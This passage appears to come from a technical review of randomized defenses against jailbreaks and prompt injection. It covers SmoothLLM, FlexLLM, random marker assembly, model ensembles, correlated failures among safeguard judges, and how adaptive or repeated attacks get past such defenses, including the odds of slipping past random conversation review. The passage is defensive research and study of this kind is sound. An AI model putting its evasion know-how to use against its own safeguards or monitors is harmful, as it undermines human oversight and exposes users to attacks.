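Some jailbreaks add a string of odd-looking characters to a harmful request. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that these strings usually stop working if a few of their characters change. Their defense has four steps:

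1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and randomly change a share $q$ of the characters in each.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Use an automatic judge to decide whether each answer is harmful.
4. Take a majority vote, and return a randomly chosen answer from the winning side.

This is a vote over many draws, like randomized smoothing, so it works well only if an altered copy usually stops the attack.

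Robey and colleagues tested the defense on two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2. Without it, GCG, an attack that adds strings of this type, succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Replacing random characters in more than six copies brought both rates below 1%. Using two copies with 10% of characters replaced lowered them to 13.9% and 3.1%. The defense needs $N$ model runs per query and makes answers to ordinary queries worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a common-sense reasoning test fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

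SmoothLLM also has a guarantee, but it assumes that a jailbreak fails exactly when at least $k$ characters of the added string change. Attack prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the added string. Changing 10% of such a prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the string. If $k$ is 5, the attack fails on nearly every altered copy of the prompt. Unlike an image certificate, which covers every perturbation within its radius, this guarantee covers only attacks that are fragile in the assumed way.

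Jailbreaks in ordinary language are less fragile, since a few typos rarely hide what a paragraph means. SmoothLLM halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack that rewords the whole request, on Vicuna and GPT-4, and reduced it much more on GPT-3.5. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a small version of the defense, with four altered copies, on Vicuna. The defense reduced the success rate of a fixed string of odd characters from 32% to 5%, but reduced that of an attack that built its prompts from ordinary sentences only from 74% to 65%.

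*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes rewording each copy of the prompt instead of changing its characters, because changing characters reduces ordinary performance too much for the protection it gives.

### Decoding settings and system prompts

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and its decoding settings determine how it picks one. For example, a higher temperature makes it pick unlikely tokens more often. Some settings make a model easier to jailbreak than others.

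In *FlexLLM*, Chen, Guo and Yan (2024) proposed a moving-target defense that draws the settings at random for each query. They tested many combinations on harmful requests and used the results to set the selection probabilities. They also varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), using versions that ChatGPT had rephrased.

Their test used four jailbreak attacks on five open models with about seven billion parameters each. On Dolphin, a model without the usual restrictions, the average success rate fell from 33% to 15%. The other four models left little room for improvement, because the attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time on average without a defense.

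A further experiment separated the random choice from the rest of the method. Averaged over all twenty pairs of model and attack, the success rates were:

| Defense | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| One fixed decoding setting | 16.0 |
| Random decoding settings | 14.9 |
| Full method | 4.0 |

Random settings alone gained about one point. The rest of the gain came from how the researchers chose the settings and system prompts, so using one well-chosen combination every time might have worked nearly as well. It isn't clear how they chose the settings, because the printed algorithm makes a setting less likely the more often it led to a refusal, which would favour unsafe settings on harmful requests.

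### Markers around untrusted text

An application that summarizes documents often puts each document between two markers and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. An attacker who knows the markers can imitate them inside a document to make the attacker's instructions look as if they came from the developer.

In *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) proposed polymorphic prompt assembling, which draws a pair of markers at random from a list for each request. They repeatedly tested the markers and generated variations of the best ones, ending with a list of 84 pairs. Choosing a pair takes 0.06 milliseconds, while a guard model can take 100 or more.

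They tested a summarizing application with 1,200 injection texts of twelve kinds, submitting each text five times. The injections succeeded about 2% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 4% on DeepSeek-V3, and 8% on Llama 3.3. These results include no undefended application for comparison, so they don't show how much the random markers helped. The fixed wording around the markers clearly mattered. In an earlier test on GPT-3.5, injection success rates ranged from 21% to 95% across five ways of explaining the same list of markers to the model.

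Wang and colleagues also calculated the risk from an attacker who knows the whole list and guesses one of its $n$ pairs. If a correct guess always works and a wrong one works with average probability $\bar P$, the attacker succeeds with probability

$$\frac1n+\frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar P .$$

With 100 pairs and $\bar P=5\%$, this is 5.95%. A longer list reduces only the first term, so the result can't fall below the chance that a wrong guess works. The formula also doesn't account for a text written to work against many pairs at once, which would be equivalent to a joint perturbation.

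Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, replaced the fixed list with new markers computed for each request from the time, a session identifier and a random number. On Llama 3.3, one newer injection text succeeded in 88 of 100 runs with the fixed list and 38 of 100 with the new markers. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it succeeded in 45 and 38 runs, a difference that could be due to chance.

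The improvement on Llama 3.3 may have little to do with unpredictability. The researchers had written the injection text in advance, and no markers leaked during those runs. The new design also switched to the long, labelled marker format that Wang and colleagues had found most effective. Fresh markers have a clearer advantage when the model reveals them, because a revealed marker is useless for the next request. One injection text that asked the model to repeat its markers always succeeded with both designs.

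### A random model or filter

Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023), in *Jailbreaker in Jail*, came closest to the original idea. Their system sends each prompt to eight language models, discards harmful answers and refusals, and returns one of the remaining answers at random. They reported that this reduced the attack success rate from 37.5% to 0%.

The test used only four prompts, and the 37.5% means that three of the eight models gave a harmful answer to the worst one. Over all four prompts, 5 of the 32 answers were harmful, so picking a model at random without the filter would have failed about 16% of the time. The filter provided the protection by discarding the bad answers, which left none for the random choice to avoid. The system also runs all eight models on every query, so it loses the saving in computation that makes a randomized ensemble attractive.

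More recent work usually doesn't choose models or filters at random. *SafeRoute* (2025) trains a small classifier to identify the prompts that need a large guard model and sends the rest to a smaller one. This saves computation, but the classifier's accuracy depends on the examples it was trained on.

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) uses the same type of game as MTDeep, but its defender tries to block lines of attack instead of switching models. With a limit of 100 queries, it lowered the jailbreak rate on Qwen-Plus from 31% to 18%. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, suggest that such games could help decide which models to deploy for which tasks. Their paper is a research proposal and does not test a system that draws models at random.

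### How language models differ from image classifiers

An image attack can change each pixel value in tiny steps. Text has no equivalent, because replacing even one character or word is a discrete change that may alter the meaning. Gradients can suggest which replacements to try, but they are much less reliable for text than for images.

Adversarial risk also depends on the attack budget, meaning which changes the attacker may make, and researchers have no standard budget for prompts. A jailbreak can be any text that gets the same harmful help, however different it looks from the original request. Researchers can still calculate the matching penny gap for a particular collection of prompts, but the result doesn't apply to prompts outside it.

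Commercial providers usually keep their models' weights secret, so attackers have to learn from the model's answers or develop prompts on other models. With an open-weight model, attackers have the weights and can run the model without any filter that sits outside it.

Robust accuracy is an average over inputs, which suits a classifier that makes many separate decisions. But for some harmful requests to a language model, one success is enough, because the attacker can save the answer and use it later.

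Language-model providers can log queries, limit their number and ban accounts, none of which is possible when an attacker studies an image classifier offline. These measures work better against jailbreaks than against prompt injections. Someone who puts instructions on a web page may never send the provider a query, and the account that triggers the attack belongs to the victim.

### Do language-model safeguards fail together?

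*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence on current models. Yang studied safeguards that decide whether to allow each action an AI agent is about to take, such as deleting a database. They were tested on 1,119 actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. One safeguard was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were four language models acting as judges, including recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

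| Pair | Missed by each alone (%) | Missed by both if independent (%) | Missed by both, measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4 and 10.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Two judges | 10.5 and 10.5 | 1.1 | 5.2 |

The rules and the judge failed almost independently, but the two judges missed the same actions nearly five times as often as independent judges would have. Yang also found that improving one safeguard doesn't always improve the combination. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

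Language models from different companies may fail together because they share training data, design choices or evaluation methods, as *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) points out. But some cases are also harder than others, and Yang could attribute 32% to 62% of the judges' shared failures to difficulty, depending on the method.

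Alotaibi and Ahmed had the same problem with seven safeguards around one model. They attacked each safeguard separately and recorded which harmful requests got through. Among the safeguards other than the guard model, which blocked almost everything, pairwise correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. However, two runs of the same attack on the undefended model had a correlation of 0.62. The safeguards may therefore have failed on the same requests mainly because those requests were easier to get answered.

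The image research therefore carries over in part. Similar language models tend to miss the same things, and a mixture of different kinds of safeguard can do better. The identity for the matching penny gap also applies to filters, because it doesn't depend on what the inputs are. But Yang used a fixed set of actions not tailored to the safeguards. This argument leaves open how often a determined attacker can find one prompt that gets past several current models, and the image results can only suggest an answer.

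### Can attackers plan for the random choice?

An attacker can apply the idea behind expectation over transformation to text by scoring each candidate prompt on several random draws and keeping those that do well on average.

Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on SmoothLLM and found it no stronger than the ordinary one. They couldn't compute gradients through the random character changes, so they attacked a smooth substitute and transferred the results. The original tests of the Barrage of Random Transforms also relied on substitutes, and this turned out to be the tests' weak point, so a failed attack on a substitute is poor evidence that a better attack would fail too.

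Alotaibi and Ahmed's attack scored prompts on the defended system and kept most of its success, at 65% compared with 74%. This is direct evidence that an attacker can plan for randomly altered copies. It doesn't show how much the planning mattered, since fluent prompts might work despite typos anyway. There is less evidence about random choices between models. The image attacks built for mixtures, such as ARC and the Lattice Climber Attack, depend on gradients and small steps, so only their general strategy of looking for a shared weakness carries over.

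### Weak tests

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve recent language-model defenses with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of them. Earlier image defenses followed the same pattern.

A safeguard's measured strength can change completely depending on the attack used to test it. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a filter that flags improbable text. It blocked every prompt containing a string of odd characters but none of the fluent ones. Their guard model let through 3% of attacks of one type and 19% of another, even though the second type was allowed only a thirtieth as much computation.

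Random safeguards have been tested just as leniently. *FlexLLM* was tested on prompts that other researchers had prepared earlier, and Wang and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work. In Wang and colleagues' tests, injections that split an instruction into pieces succeeded 1.6% of the time on Llama 3.3. Dorzhiev and Liu used one such injection against the same model and the fixed list of markers, and it succeeded in 87% of 30 runs, so a low average over many injections can hide one that works almost every time.

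Attacks on language models are also generally harder to score than attacks on image classifiers, because someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful rather than just check whether the classifier named the correct class. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the same automatic grader the same answer twice, its verdict changed 4.7% of the time. On 618 answers, most of them chosen because they were hard to grade, a human annotator counted 494 successful attacks and the automatic graders counted 402. Differences of a few points between defenses may therefore come from the grading.

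### Repeated attempts

Language models usually sample their answers, so a user who sends the same prompt twice may get different replies even without a randomized defense. Replies can still vary when the model always chooses the most likely token. Alotaibi and Ahmed used this setting, and 6% of the answers changed when they reran the same prompts, because small differences in the arithmetic changed which token ranked highest.

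Most tests report the average success rate of a single attempt. Wang and colleagues submitted each injection five times and reported an 8.17% success rate on Llama 3.3 over all attempts. If the same injections succeeded every time, an attacker would gain nothing by repeating them. If the attempts were independent, 35% of the injections would succeed at least once in five attempts. Under their formula for a known list of 100 markers, a 5.95% chance of success per attempt becomes a 71% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts.

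Alotaibi and Ahmed's results give a rough idea of what happens in practice. They ran each attack three times from different starting points. The correlation between runs was 0.62 without a defense and 0.42 with altered copies, so the random defense made it harder to predict which requests would succeed. Treating the runs as equally strong gives these estimates:

| Defense | Success in one run (%) | Success in at least one of two runs (%) |
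|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 81 |
| Four altered copies and a vote | 65 | 78 |

The defense's advantage shrinks from nine points to three. Each run was a new search for a prompt, so this does not directly test resubmitting the same one. The case against fresh randomness for identical prompts still relies mostly on the repeated-attempt formula and the image experiments.

### One filter at random, or both?

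Suppose a provider has two filters, each of which lets through 10% of ordinary harmful prompts and blocks 5% of harmless ones. The provider can always use the same filter, pick one at random for each prompt, or run both and block the prompt if either flags it. The filters' blind spots may be shared, so that both miss exactly the same prompts, or separate, so that each catches everything the other misses.

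Suppose also that a skilled attacker knows both filters and can reword any request to fit the blind spot of either one.

| | One filter | Random draw | Both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful prompts let through, shared blind spots | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Ordinary harmful prompts let through, separate blind spots | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Skilled attacker's success, shared blind spots | 100% | 100% | 100% |
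| Skilled attacker's success, separate blind spots | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| The same after ten attempts | 100% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 5% | 5% | 5% to 10% |
| Checks per prompt | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Choosing one of the two filters at random does not help against ordinary harmful prompts, because the resulting miss rate is the average of the two filters' miss rates, however much the filters overlap. Random choice helps only in the fourth row, where the attacker has to guess which filter will run. Running both filters works better there, and it still works after repeated attempts.

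Real filters fall between the two extremes. If they miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same prompts and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

If two filters each miss 10% of dangerous actions, both miss the same action 1% of the time when $\rho$, the correlation between their misses, is zero. That rises to 4.9% when $\rho$ is 0.43, the typical correlation between Yang's judges under a stricter definition of a miss. On Yang's data, choosing at random between the rules and the judge would miss about 12% of dangerous actions, while running both missed 1.3%.

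The main drawback of running more filters is false refusals. In the example, the rate doubles to 10% if the filters block different harmless prompts. With a random draw, a user whose prompt only one filter blocks can try again and will often get through, just as an attacker can. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards separately and predicted that together they would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but the combination refused 83%. But a provider doesn't have to use every safeguard. Luo (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared 15 defenses against 19 attacks and found that well-chosen combinations improved safety substantially with little loss of usefulness.

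The random draw halves the number of checks, which matters if both filters are large models but much less if one is a set of text-matching rules, since those take very little computation. Yang's results suggest that a model and a set of rules are also the pair least likely to fail together.

A random draw is easiest to justify when the provider can run only one check per prompt, the filters are about equally good, and attackers get few attempts. In the example with separate blind spots, suppose the provider bans an attacker once it recognizes a failed attempt as an attack. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding stays at 50% if the provider recognizes every failure, but rises to 91% if it recognizes only one in ten.

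Providers can also use randomness to decide which conversations to inspect. The security games that Kim and colleagues want to apply to AI have helped schedule patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, where guards can't be everywhere at once. If a provider closely reviews a random 5% of conversations, an attacker who needs 50 of them has a 92% chance of being reviewed at least once. Repeated attempts therefore help the defender, but an attacker who succeeds in the first conversation has only a 5% chance of being reviewed.
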